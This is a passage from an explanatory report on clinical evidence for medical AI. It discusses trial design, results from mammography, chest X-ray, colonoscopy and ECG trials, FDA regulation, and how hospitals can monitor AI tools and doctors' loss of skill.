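This formula assumes that patients' results are independent, but patients of the same clinician tend to have similar results, much like one radiologist's readings in a reader study. The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the share of the variation in outcomes that comes from differences between clinicians. If each clinician sees m patients, the trial needs more patients by a factor called the design effect:

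1 + (m − 1) × ICC = 1 + 89 × 0.01 = 1.89

for 90 patients per clinician and an ICC of 0.01. The requirement rises to about 20,400 patients per arm.

| Fall in failure rate | Per arm, randomising patients | Per arm, randomising clinicians |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0% to 1.0% | 2,300 | 4,400 |
| 2.0% to 1.5% | 10,800 | 20,400 |
| 2.0% to 1.74% (13% fewer failures) | 42,600 | 80,500 |

The trial analysed about 4,700 patients per arm. That was enough to detect a halving, but under these assumptions the trial had only about a 27% chance of detecting a fall to 1.5%. Bilal Mateen, one of the authors, told Michigan Public that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference.

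Enrolling more patients with the same clinicians wouldn't have solved the problem. With an ICC of 0.01, one clinician's patients, however many there are, provide at most as much information as 100 independent patients. The 52 clinicians in the AI arm could therefore have provided the equivalent of at most 5,200, less than half of the 10,800 needed. A conclusive trial would have to recruit hundreds of clinicians, but Penda has little more than 100.

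Randomising patients would avoid this increase in sample size, and it can be the better choice if contamination is small. If control patients got a tenth of the AI's benefit, the measured difference would shrink by a tenth and the trial would need about 13,300 patients per arm, far fewer than 20,400. The two designs need equal numbers when control patients get about 27% of the benefit. At Penda, control patients could well have got more than that. In the 2025 study, the share of visits with an unresolved red alert fell by up to 20 percentage points in the AI group, while the share that began with a red alert fell by 10. Perhaps half of the improvement therefore came from what clinicians had learned, which they would also have used with control patients.

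## What trials in imaging, endoscopy and electrocardiography found

When AI analyses a test that patients are already having, such as a mammogram, researchers can enrol far more people than Penda's clinics could. A few trials of this kind of AI followed patients long enough to measure their health. Others recorded enough of the steps between the AI's output and patients' health to show at which step a gain was lost.

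### Breast screening in Sweden

Most European screening programmes have two radiologists read every mammogram. The MASAI trial tested whether AI could remove many of the second readings without more cancers being missed. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial's main result. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 Swedish women to screening with or without AI. In the AI arm, the software sent low-risk mammograms to one radiologist and high-risk ones to two, and marked suspicious areas for them. In the control arm, two radiologists read every mammogram.

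The primary outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear mammogram and before the next screening, or within two years of a woman's last screening. These cancers are often more advanced or aggressive than those found at screening. Their rate is also a better measure of a programme than the number of cancers it finds, because a programme can raise that number by detecting tumours that would never have caused harm.

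| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The researchers had set a non-inferiority margin of 20%, or about one extra interval cancer per 2,800 women. The ratio of the two rates was 0.88, with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The upper end is below 1.20, so the AI met the non-inferiority criterion. An earlier analysis of the trial found that the AI reduced radiologists' reading workload by 44%.

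ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026), a news report based on material from The Lancet, goes further. It states that AI reduces breast cancer diagnoses in the years after screening by 12%. That figure is the ratio of 0.88 without its confidence interval, which runs from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. The difference between the arms was 11 cancers among more than 100,000 women. If the AI had no effect on interval cancers, chance alone would still produce a gap at least this large about 41% of the time. A trial with 80% power to confirm a real reduction of 12% would need nearly 600,000 women in each arm, about 11 times as many as MASAI had.

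The AI arm also had fewer interval cancers that were invasive (75 against 89), large (38 against 48) or of an aggressive subtype (43 against 59). Gommers and colleagues report these counts only descriptively. The groups overlap, so the three differences are not independent evidence, and even the largest, 16 fewer aggressive cancers, could be due to chance.

The rise in sensitivity was statistically significant, but it doesn't show that interval cancers fell. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by the total of those cancers and interval cancers. If the AI arm had found its 338 cancers and still had 93 interval cancers, its sensitivity would have been 338/431, or 78.4%. About 4.6 of the 6.7 percentage points gained therefore come just from finding more cancers at screening.

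It is unclear how many of the women with those extra cancers benefited. Random assignment should have given the two arms nearly the same number of cancers, yet doctors diagnosed 420 in the AI arm and 355 in the control arm. Without the AI, most of the extra cancers would probably have stayed hidden for more than two years. Some would have become dangerous later, and finding them early may save lives. Others might never have caused symptoms, in which case the women had treatment they didn't need. The next screening round should help show which was more common. If the AI mostly led to earlier diagnoses, that round should find fewer cancers in the AI arm than in the control arm.

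The results don't compare deaths from breast cancer, and two years would have been too short for a useful comparison. The trial is good evidence that the Swedish programme can do much less reading without a large increase in interval cancers. Nobody had shown that much for the older computer-aided detection before American clinics adopted it.

Topol cites MASAI as part of his case for using AI on every mammogram. The trial's results may not carry over to the United States, where one radiologist usually reads each mammogram, so there is usually no second reading to eliminate. MASAI also used only one AI system and one type of mammography machine, and its radiologists were moderately to highly experienced.

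### Chest X-rays in England

LungIMPACT tested a narrower use of AI, moving suspicious chest X-rays to the front of the queue. Woznitza, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway*, analysed 93,326 X-rays that family doctors had requested from five English hospital trusts. Software called qXR analysed every X-ray, and whoever wrote the report could see its marks. On randomly chosen days, it also notified the department of each X-ray that looked abnormal, so that staff could report it first. Both arms used the AI, but only one used it to prioritise X-rays.

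| Median time from X-ray to | Prioritisation on | Prioritisation off |
|---|---|---|
| Report | 34 hours | 47 hours |
| Any CT scan | 53 days | 53 days |
| CT scan, counting only those within 14 days | 8 days | 8 days |
| Lung cancer diagnosis | 44 days | 46 days |
| Start of cancer treatment | 76 days | 72.5 days |

Only the difference in reporting time was statistically significant. The stage of the cancers at diagnosis also did not differ significantly. The figure of 53 days is longer than the time to diagnosis because it includes many scans that doctors ordered later for unrelated reasons. The scans within 14 days are a better guide to what happened after a suspicious X-ray.

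The time saved on the report was lost before the CT scan. English guidance calls for a CT scan within 72 hours of a suspicious X-ray, preferably on the same day. During the trial, hospitals did only 172 same-day scans, 88 with prioritisation and 84 without. Nick Woznitza told UCLH that the delay came from the steps after the report, such as telling the patient and finding a CT appointment. Faster reports could have brought diagnosis forward by 13 hours at most.

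Faster reporting had worked in an earlier trial with some of the same researchers, Woznitza, Ghimire and colleagues' *Impact of radiographer immediate reporting of X-rays of the chest* (2022). A radiographer reported the X-ray immediately and could send the patient straight for a CT scan. The median time to a lung cancer diagnosis fell from 63 days to 32, although only 49 patients had cancer. According to LungIMPACT's public registration, ISRCTN's *Does triage of chest X-rays with artificial intelligence shorten the time* (2023), its patients might also be asked to wait for a check and have a CT scan the same day "if possible", but this was rarely possible. The LungIMPACT researchers chose not to require immediate review because that would have tested a new way of organising care as well as the AI.

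Woznitza and colleagues write that the trial "conclusively" showed that prioritisation had no impact on the time to diagnosis. The result is less certain than that, because the confidence interval runs from 17% shorter to 16% longer, or about a week either way. But a saving of 13 hours could hardly have had a large effect, so the advice that similar hospitals should not pay for this feature is sound.

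The trial can't show whether the AI helps people read X-rays, because nobody read them without it. Woznitza and colleagues suspect that the time to CT would also have differed little between AI and no AI, but they have no data to test this. Their results for the 558 patients with lung cancer suggest where there might be a benefit.

| Report | AI | Patients | Median time to diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
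| Abnormal | Abnormal | 450 | 38 days |
| Abnormal | Normal | 22 | 50 days |
| Normal | Abnormal | 53 | 106 days |
| Normal | Normal | 33 | 177 days |

If the people writing the reports had also found something in the 53 cases where only the AI did, some of those patients might have been diagnosed two months earlier. Fifty-three is an upper limit, because the AI may have marked something unrelated to the cancer, such as an enlarged heart. The researchers know of only a few cases in which the person writing the report definitely made an error.

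Acting on every disagreement would also create a lot of work. The AI and the report differed on 28,261 X-rays, or 30% of the total. Experts reviewed 26,505 of these and found nothing that needed action in 81%. The detailed results give 4,994 X-rays with actionable findings. The paper's summary gives 6,750 because it wrongly includes the 1,756 that nobody reviewed.

### Polyps and bowel cancer

In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes polyps, especially adenomas, which can turn into cancer. Detection software marks possible polyps on the live video. Researchers have run more randomised trials of this software than of almost any other medical AI. *AI and Polyp Detection During Colonoscopy* summarises a 2024 analysis by Soleymanjahi and colleagues that combined 44 of these trials. The last row of the table comes from *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal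 Cancer*, a 2026 review.

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with at least one adenoma found | 36.7% | 44.7% |
| Adenomas found per colonoscopy | 0.78 | 0.98 |
| Adenomas missed | 35.3% | 16.1% |
| Patients with advanced neoplasia found | 11.5% | 12.7% |

The share of adenomas missed comes from trials that gave each patient two colonoscopies in a row and counted an adenoma as missed if only the second found it. Finding 84% of adenomas instead of 65% would raise the number found by about 30%, which is close to the actual rise of 26%.

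Advanced neoplasia means cancer or an adenoma with features that make cancer more likely, such as large size. With AI, doctors found an adenoma in 8 more of every 100 patients, but advanced neoplasia in only about 1 more. Most of the additional patients therefore had only lower-risk adenomas.

Experts disagree about whether removing the extra adenomas found with AI prevents cancer. Doctors who find adenomas in a larger share of their patients have fewer patients who later develop bowel cancer, so supporters of the software expect it to reduce cancer too. Topol counts colonoscopy among the fields where medicine is neglecting AI that works. But doctors with high detection rates may also be better at spotting flat lesions and removing polyps completely. Software that raises the detection rate mainly by finding more tiny adenomas, most of which would never become cancer, may not protect patients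 as much.

Detection software can also lead to more colonoscopies for patients, because doctors schedule the next examination partly by how many adenomas they found. Hsu, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Computer-Assisted Colonoscopy in High–Adenoma Detection Rate Settings in a High-Risk Population*, randomised 1,356 people in Taiwan, at hospitals whose doctors already found many adenomas. Detection with the software was non-inferior, a weak result for a product meant to increase detection. In an exploratory analysis, detection rose significantly only among people who had first had a positive stool test. Most of the extra adenomas were tiny, and under American recommendations they led to more intensive follow-up.

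Another trial, *A computer-aided detection system in the everyday setting*, found almost no difference in adenoma detection among 497 patients at seven hospitals in Europe and Canada. Experienced doctors found adenomas in 38.4% of patients with the software and 37.7% without it. The confidence interval implied by these percentages runs from about 8 points worse to 9 points better with the software, so the trial does not rule out the 8-point gain in the combined analysis.

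Sessile serrated lesions matter more to the dispute than tiny adenomas do, because these flat polyps can become cancer and are easy to miss. In the everyday trial, doctors found 0.30 of these lesions per colonoscopy with the software and 0.19 without it, a barely significant difference. Two analyses, each combining 48 trials, reached different results. *Comparative Performance of Artificial Intelligence‐Based Computer‐Aided Detection Systems for Colorectal Polyps* found that the share of patients with a detected lesion of this type rose by 36% with one product, ENDO-AID, and by 25% with another, GI Genius. The second analysis, described in *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, found no significant improvement with any product for these lesions or for advanced adenomas. Few trials have compared products directly, and the software changes between versions, so it is hard to tell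 which analysis is closer to the truth.

According to the same review, current clinical guidance recommends neither for nor against routine use, because the evidence on outcomes that matter to patients is of very low certainty. A trial could settle the question, but it would have to be very large. Suppose 0.5% of people develop bowel cancer in the ten years after a colonoscopy and AI would prevent a tenth of those cancers. A trial with 80% power would then need about 300,000 people in each arm and ten years of follow-up. Without such a trial, guideline panels have to estimate the benefit from the polyps found and weigh it against the additional colonoscopies and a possible loss of skill among doctors who come to depend on the software.

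### Electrocardiograms and deaths

An electrocardiogram (ECG) is a quick recording of the heart's electrical activity. One trial of AI for ECGs used death as its primary outcome and found a benefit. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality*, enrolled 15,965 hospital patients in Taiwan under the care of 39 physicians. The AI used each patient's ECG to estimate their risk of dying. Physicians received a warning about a patient in the AI arm if the estimated risk was higher than that of 95% of an earlier reference population. About 10% of hospital patients were above this threshold.

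| | With alerts | Without alerts | Hazard ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Died within 90 days, all patients | 3.6% | 4.3% | 0.83 (0.70 to 0.99) |
| Died within 90 days, high-risk ECG | | | 0.69 (0.53 to 0.90) |
| Died of heart disease, high-risk ECG | 0.2% | 2.4% | 0.07 (0.01 to 0.56) |

A hazard ratio of 0.83 means that the death rate was 17% lower with the alerts, or about seven fewer deaths per 1,000 patients. The benefit appeared mainly among patients with high-risk ECGs, which is expected if the alerts caused it, because only those patients triggered them. High-risk patients in the AI arm also received more intensive care, which makes the result more believable than a difference in deaths alone would. The same physicians treated both arms, so any contamination would have made the difference smaller.

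The true benefit could still be very small, because the confidence interval for the main result almost reaches 1. It is also unclear how the alerts prevented deaths. With about 800 high-risk patients in each arm, the percentages imply roughly 2 deaths from heart disease with alerts and 19 without. This difference of 17 is less than a third of the overall difference of about 56 deaths. Most of the remaining difference must have come from deaths with other causes, such as infection or cancer, for which an ECG doesn't point to a specific treatment. The warnings may have just made physicians watch very ill patients more closely. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that they have not fully explained the effect. Many of them could also profit if hospitals outside Taiwan's military system buy the software.

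Topol, in *When medical AI is lifesaving*, notes that none of the 88 earlier randomised trials of medical AI he had reviewed aimed primarily to reduce deaths. Two years later, *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* found no other trial in its field with a reduction in deaths as its primary result. Nobody appears to have repeated the trial. In *Artificial intelligence in cardiovascular care*, Ong, Ang and colleagues (2026) searched for randomised trials up to April 2026 and listed no second test of such an alert.

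The closest thing to a follow-up is *Artificial intelligence-assisted diagnosis and prognostication in low ejection fraction using electrocardiograms*, another Taiwanese trial, with 13,631 patients. It used AI to detect weakly pumping hearts, as in the primary care trial described at the start. New diagnoses rose by half, but after 30 days 4.3% of patients had died with the AI and 4.5% without it (hazard ratio 1.00, 0.84 to 1.17). This doesn't contradict Lin and colleagues, because the AI predicted something different and patients were followed for less time. Treatment for a weak heart can take months or years to prevent deaths. *Artificial intelligence–enabled electrocardiography for assessment of left ventricular systolic dysfunction* notes that neither this trial nor the one in primary care was designed to show that patients benefit.

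AI for ECGs has also sped up emergency treatment. *Randomized Controlled Trials Evaluating Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Care* describes a trial with 43,234 patients in which the software alerted doctors to heart attacks caused by a blocked artery. Among emergency patients with such an attack, the median time from arrival to reopening the artery fell from 96 minutes to 82. In LungIMPACT, by contrast, earlier alerts did not lead to earlier scans. Hospitals treat this kind of heart attack as an emergency and can call in a team at once, so faster diagnosis is more likely to lead to faster treatment. Faster treatment doesn't prove better survival, but it is a good proxy here because heart muscle dies while the artery stays blocked.

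The largest trial in Ong and colleagues' review found no benefit. Researchers gave some British primary care practices stethoscopes that use AI to check for heart disease, then counted new diagnoses of heart failure among 1.55 million patients. The rate was 6% lower at practices with the stethoscopes (confidence interval 14% lower to 2% higher). Most of these patients were presumably never examined with the device, so a benefit to those who were would be hard to detect. The trial is therefore better evidence about the effect of giving practices the stethoscopes than about the stethoscopes' accuracy.

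### How many AI trials succeed

Three reviews have counted how often randomised trials of medical AI have favourable results. The broadest is Han, Acosta and colleagues' *Randomised controlled trials evaluating artificial intelligence in clinical practice* (2024). The others are *Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare*, which also covers chatbots and apps for patients, and Ong and colleagues' review of trials in heart disease and stroke.

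| Review | Searched up to | Trials | Favourable primary result |
|---|---|---|---|
| All specialties (2024) | November 2023 | 86 | 70 (81%) |
| All healthcare, including apps for patients | January 2026 | 54 | 40 (74%) |
| Heart disease and stroke | April 2026 | 31 | 22 (71%) |

These rates are far higher than in the survey of diagnostic tests mentioned earlier, where 12 of 103 trials found a significant effect on an outcome important to patients. The comparison unfairly favours AI, because most AI trials measured something easier to change. In Han and colleagues' review, 46 of the 86 trials had a primary outcome such as the number of polyps found. Another 18 measured how well clinicians managed care, for example how long patients' blood sugar stayed in the target range. Fifteen measured patients' behaviour or symptoms, and seven measured clinicians' decisions.

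*Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare* makes the evidence sound stronger than it is by counting diagnostic accuracy as a clinical outcome. It also describes Han and colleagues as finding better clinical outcomes in most trials, although more than half of those trials measured detection or accuracy.

Ong and colleagues apply a stricter definition, under which only 3 of their 31 trials had what they call a hard clinical outcome as the primary outcome. All three found a benefit. One is the Taiwanese trial of mortality alerts. In another, cardiologists treating patients with an irregular heartbeat used AI to find additional areas of heart tissue to destroy, and the irregular heartbeat came back less often. The third randomised hospitals in China to use or not use an AI system that helps doctors treat strokes. Among 21,603 patients, the rate of new strokes, heart attacks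 and deaths from vascular disease within three months was 26% lower with the system (confidence interval 7% to 42%).

Three successes out of three is encouraging, but three trials are too few to estimate how often AI improves patients' health. Trials with disappointing results are also less likely to reach a journal, and Han and colleagues warn that this probably raised the success rate in their review. Many of the trials are also not very independent of one another. Of the 37 in gastroenterology, 24 came from four groups, three of them companies that make the software. Ong and colleagues judged only 7 of the 31 trials they reviewed to be at low risk of bias, partly because patients and clinicians usually knew whether the AI was being used.

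AI didn't reliably save time. Han and colleagues' review included 52 trials that measured how long the work took. AI significantly reduced the time in 18 of them, significantly increased it in 13, and made no significant difference in 21. Colonoscopy and other gastroenterology trials accounted for 12 of the 13 increases, while AI saved time in all five radiology trials that measured it.

Most of the trials were also too small to test whether AI saves lives. The median trial in that review analysed 359 patients. If 4.3% of patients would die without AI, as in the Taiwanese trial, a trial of that size would have an 80% chance of detecting the benefit only if the AI prevented nearly every death.

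## Deciding on adoption and checking the results

Most hospitals have to decide whether to use an AI before any trial has measured its effect on patients' health. They can still run other checks themselves, but many don't. A study led by Paige Nong of the University of Minnesota, described in ICT&health's *AI in healthcare* (2026), found that about 65% of US hospitals used AI-assisted tools to make predictions about patients. Only two thirds of those hospitals had assessed the tools' accuracy, so more than one in five US hospitals were using tools whose accuracy they had not assessed.

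### Matching the evidence to the decision

The evidence a hospital needs depends on what the AI will do there. In August 2026 the FDA suggested a way to rank uses by risk, in a discussion paper on generative AI (AI that produces text or images, such as a language model). Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains that the risk rises with how strongly the software directs the user, or acts by itself, and with how much harm a wrong output could do. The same idea works for older kinds of AI:

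| What the AI does | What the hospital needs to know | Suitable evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts notes for a doctor to check | Does it save time, and do doctors catch its errors? | A trial that measured working time, and an audit of the notes |
| Moves suspicious scans up the queue | Do patients get the next test or treatment sooner? | A silent trial, then a study of time to treatment |
| Marks possible disease for a reader | Do readers find more disease without too many false alarms? | A reader study, then a comparison in live care |
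| Replaces the second reader of a mammogram | Does the programme miss more cancers? | A randomised non-inferiority trial that counts interval cancers |

The hospital should also ask who used the AI in these studies, because a result from experienced readers may not hold for trainees, who accepted far more of the false marks in the aneurysm experiment. The hospital should ask which version they used too, because the company may have changed the software since.

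### What US regulators require

Companies usually bring radiology AI to the American market through 510(k) clearance, which requires them to show that a product is about as safe and effective as one already on sale. The FDA cleared at least 255 radiology AI products this way in 2025 (Carey, *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*). For software that marks abnormalities, the main evidence can be a reader study. Clearance therefore doesn't show that patients do better, or that the software will work on a particular hospital's scanners. The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA, 2026) told the FDA that many practices find AI performs worse than expected on their own patients.

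On 1 April 2026 the FDA refused to relax this review. Harrison.ai, a radiology AI company, had petitioned the agency to let firms that already had a clearance sell further products of the same type without applying again. In return, according to the American College of Radiology (ACR), the firms would have monitored the products after sale, told users more about them and limited the number of sites. The company complained of an "innovation gap" in American radiology AI, according to AuntMinnie's *Petition to U.S. FDA proposes alternative pathway for radiology AI*. Most of the public comments opposed the petition.

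The FDA's best argument came from its own records. Over several years, it had put on hold every application it eventually cleared in one product category, each time partly because of problems with the performance tests or their results. Many of the companies already had an authorised product of the same general kind, so a company's earlier success is a poor guide to its next application. A hold doesn't mean that the product would have harmed anyone, however. The agency also rejected the claim that radiologists would readily notice the software's errors. When an AI flags a screening mammogram, often only a biopsy can show whether the flag was right.

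The FDA pointed the company to predetermined change control plans instead. In such a plan, a company describes future updates and how it will test them. Once the FDA agrees to the plan, the company can release those updates without a new application. The plans are currently voluntary, but RSNA wants them to be compulsory. Many products stay locked at the version the FDA cleared. Locking protects hospitals from bad updates but stops the company from correcting the software when scanners or patients change.

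Other rules are still unfinished, including the FDA's guidance on managing AI products over their lifetime, which it published in draft in January 2025. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that finishing the guidance is now a priority for the 12 months from October 2026.

Regulation of generative AI is less developed. FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* states that the August discussion paper neither changes policy nor sets out what evidence companies will need. The discussion paper describes a possible two-stage test before sale, using benchmarks and then confirmation in a clinical setting, according to AuntMinnie's *FDA issues discussion paper on GenAI medical devices*. FDA also asks in the paper whether it could accept more uncertainty before sale if companies monitored their products closely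 afterwards. Covington notes that the paper doesn't settle which programs count as medical devices or how much evidence each level of risk would require.

RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals, reports in *GenAI* that more than 500 comments arrived, with conflicting advice. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce warns in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) that badly calibrated rules could keep useful tools from patients. Scott Gottlieb, a former head of the FDA, wants Congress to write separate rules for AI that academic medical centres build and use themselves, according to RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models*.

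Some generative AI reaches patients without regulatory review. MedTech Dive reports that a pilot programme called TEMPO lets companies collect real-world data before authorisation, and that one participant provides cognitive behavioural therapy through phone calls with an AI voice. A hospital therefore can't assume that a regulator has examined the evidence for a language model it wants to use.

### Whether to wait for trials

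An April 2026 editorial in *Nature Medicine* argued that hospitals are adopting AI too early. According to Tangermann, in *Top Medical Journal Publishes Searing Article Warning Against Medical AI*, the editors found little evidence that AI tools create value for patients or health systems, and no agreement on how much evidence is enough. Jenna Wiens and Anna Goldenberg made a similar case in the journal that month. According to *Viewpoint*, in Becker's Hospital Review, they want more randomised trials, a focus on outcomes that matter to patients, and monitoring after adoption. They partly blame research funding that rewards new methods and high accuracy over studies of clinical impact. Early adoption has a precedent in mammography, where most American screening used computer-aided detection before large studies found no benefit.

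The main objection is that models change faster than trials finish. The MASAI trial enrolled its first women in 2021 and published its main result in 2026. Language models change even faster, and Topol observes that enthusiasts can blame any disappointing result on an old model. He says they should then prove that the new model does better and publish the result quickly as a preprint.

Whether a newer model would change the result depends on why the trial failed. In LungIMPACT, patients with suspicious X-rays had to wait for a CT scan, and more accurate software would not have made more scan appointments available, so the result should still hold after several generations of AI. If the trial had failed because wrong advice misled the doctors, a model with fewer errors might well have succeeded.

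Patients can also die because adoption is delayed. Topol cites software that found 73% of hidden pancreatic cancers on scans, compared with 39% for radiologists, at a median of 475 days before diagnosis. If surgery at that point would save some of these patients, others who could have been saved will die while a trial is running. But detection is only a proxy outcome, and only a study of treatment and survival can show whether earlier diagnosis saves lives.

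Researchers can shorten the wait by testing a workflow instead of a single version of the software. MASAI in effect tested a rule for how many radiologists read each mammogram. A screening programme could keep the rule when the software changes, as long as the new version passes the same accuracy tests. Keeping a workflow through updates is less safe for chatbots, because a new version that writes more persuasively could lead doctors to accept more wrong advice even if it makes fewer mistakes.

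A short reader study after each update could detect that kind of change if it is large. With ten readers and the illustrative variances used earlier, the confidence interval for the difference in AUC between two versions would extend about 0.035 on either side of the estimate. If the versions performed equally well in the study, the hospital could rule out a loss larger than about 0.035 but not a smaller one.

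A hospital can also randomise the rollout. Few hospitals can install software everywhere on the same day, so some patients have to wait anyway, and choosing the order of sites at random adds little work. When an update arrives, the hospital can randomly assign days to the old and new versions, so testing continues as the software changes. A single hospital will rarely have enough patients to detect an effect on their health, though, so hospitals would have to pool their results.

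A randomised rollout is a reasonable way to adopt a tool whose errors clinicians can easily correct. When the AI will replace a reader or act alone, a trial should come first, because the AI could miss a cancer that nobody then finds for two years. According to ICT&health, Wiens does not want to slow innovation, so the two sides may disagree more about what hospitals should do while they wait for trials than about whether to run them.

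### Monitoring

RSNA warns that radiology AI can fail silently, because a missed finding looks the same as a normal scan. The screening example from the start, with 10,000 people and 100 cases of disease, shows how hard such a failure is to notice:

| What changes | People flagged | Sick people the AI misses |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 575 | 20 |
| The disease becomes twice as common | 650 | 40 |
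| Specificity falls from 95% to 93% | 773 | 20 |
| Sensitivity falls from 80% to 60% | 555 | 40 |

A small loss of specificity produces about 200 extra flags, and staff would soon complain. The loss of sensitivity is far more dangerous, but it barely changes the number of flags.

To detect a drop in the share of cases the AI flags, the hospital has to look for missed cases. Rereading 1,000 unflagged scans would turn up about two missed cases before the change and four after it. Even if the AI's performance had stayed the same, chance would produce four or more about 14% of the time. Starting with patients who have a confirmed diagnosis and checking whether the AI flagged their earlier scans is more efficient. Among 100 such patients, the AI would have flagged about 60 instead of 80, a difference that chance is unlikely to explain. This method leaves out anyone whose disease is still undiagnosed,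 so the hospital should reread some unflagged scans as well.

Override rates are easy to collect, but they should be calculated separately for scans the AI flags and scans it doesn't. A sudden change after an update is a reason to check a sample of overrides against an independent reference standard. Reading time should be tracked alongside missed cases, since radiologists who read faster may have become more efficient or may have stopped searching carefully. If missed cases rise as reading time falls, less careful searching becomes a more likely explanation.

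The hospital should also record patients' ages, where they were referred from, and the scanner and file format used for each image. A change in any of these can alter the override rate even if radiologists behave as before.

The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) wants companies to publish a full version history and keep old versions available, so that hospitals can find out whether an update caused a problem. It also wants both hospitals and companies to report faults to the FDA. A department may run several companies' products at once, and no single company can see how they affect one another.

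### Loss of skill

AI can also change how well doctors work without it. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied this at four Polish centres that had introduced AI for colonoscopy. According to The Decoder, they analysed 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors had done without AI, some before its introduction and some after. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before and 22.4% after, a drop of 6 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5, according to HMP Global Learning Network).

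The study was observational, so detection may have fallen because the patients differed, not because doctors lost skill. If doctors began using the AI for patients who were more likely to have adenomas, the patients they examined without it would have had fewer to find. Age and sex don't explain the drop. The odds of finding an adenoma were 3.6 times as high in people aged 60 or over, but the odds ratio for the drop was 0.69 after adjustment for age and sex, close to the unadjusted 0.73. The patients could still have differed in their reasons for having a colonoscopy.

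Budzyń and Romańczyk told GI & Hepatology News that the drop appeared at several centres and in most of the doctors, each of whom had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. One or two careless doctors therefore can't explain it, though another change at all the centres could. The confidence interval is about as wide as it would be for 1,443 unrelated patients, so it probably allows too little for differences among the 19 doctors. Romańczyk suggested that over-reliance on AI was part of the cause (Rogelberg, 2025), but the study did not test this. It covered one AI system and no trainees.

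Even if the loss is real, doctors could still find more adenomas overall with the software. In the combined trials, AI raised the share of patients with a detected adenoma by 8 points. If detection rises by 8 points when the AI is on and falls by 6 when it is off, total detection increases as long as doctors use it in more than 43% of colonoscopies. But the control arms of those trials may have included doctors who had already come to depend on the AI. In the worst case, this dependence lowered detection in the control arms by the full 6 points. The true gain would then be 2 points, and total detection would increase only if doctors used the AI in more than 75% of colonoscopies.

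A better study would switch the AI off on random days and compare the results with those of centres that never had it. As a permanent practice, a hospital could switch the AI off for a few random sessions each month. Its doctors would get practice without the AI, and the hospital would learn how they would cope in an outage. However, some patients would lose whatever benefit the AI brings. Radiology departments can avoid this by hiding the AI's output only until the radiologist has recorded a first opinion.

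### A checklist for one chest X-ray tool

In this invented example, a hospital takes 40,000 chest X-rays a year, of which 200 show lung cancer. A company offers it version 4 of a tool that marks possible tumours. The FDA cleared version 3 based on a reader study in which radiologists' sensitivity rose from 70% to 78% and their specificity fell from 90% to 88%.

| Question | Answer | What the hospital does |
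|---|---|---|
| Which steps have researchers tested? | Accuracy and readers' judgement, but not treatment or health | Treats any claim about survival as unproven |
| In whose hands? | Radiologists, but radiographers report half of this hospital's X-rays | Runs a small reader study with its radiographers |
| Which version? | Version 3 | Asks for both versions' results on the same unseen cases, and for notice of every update |
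| Does it work here? | Unknown | Runs it silently for three months, on about 50 cancers, which would reveal a gross fault but measure sensitivity only to within about 12 points |
| What if it is wrong? | A false mark can lead to a CT scan, and a missing mark can reassure the reader | Has readers record a first opinion before they see the marks |
| Can the next step cope? | If the study's results hold, 16 more cancers and 796 more false alarms a year | Finds room for about 16 more CT scans a week |
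| How will it measure the effect? | No trial has done so | Switches the tool on in randomly chosen weeks and records the time to CT and to diagnosis |
| When will it stop? | Nobody has decided | Sets limits in advance for missed cancers and false alarms |

The decision to adopt the AI could depend on CT capacity. If the hospital has only ten spare appointments a week, the queue will grow by about six patients a week, and people whose cancers the radiologists would have found without the AI will wait longer for their scans.
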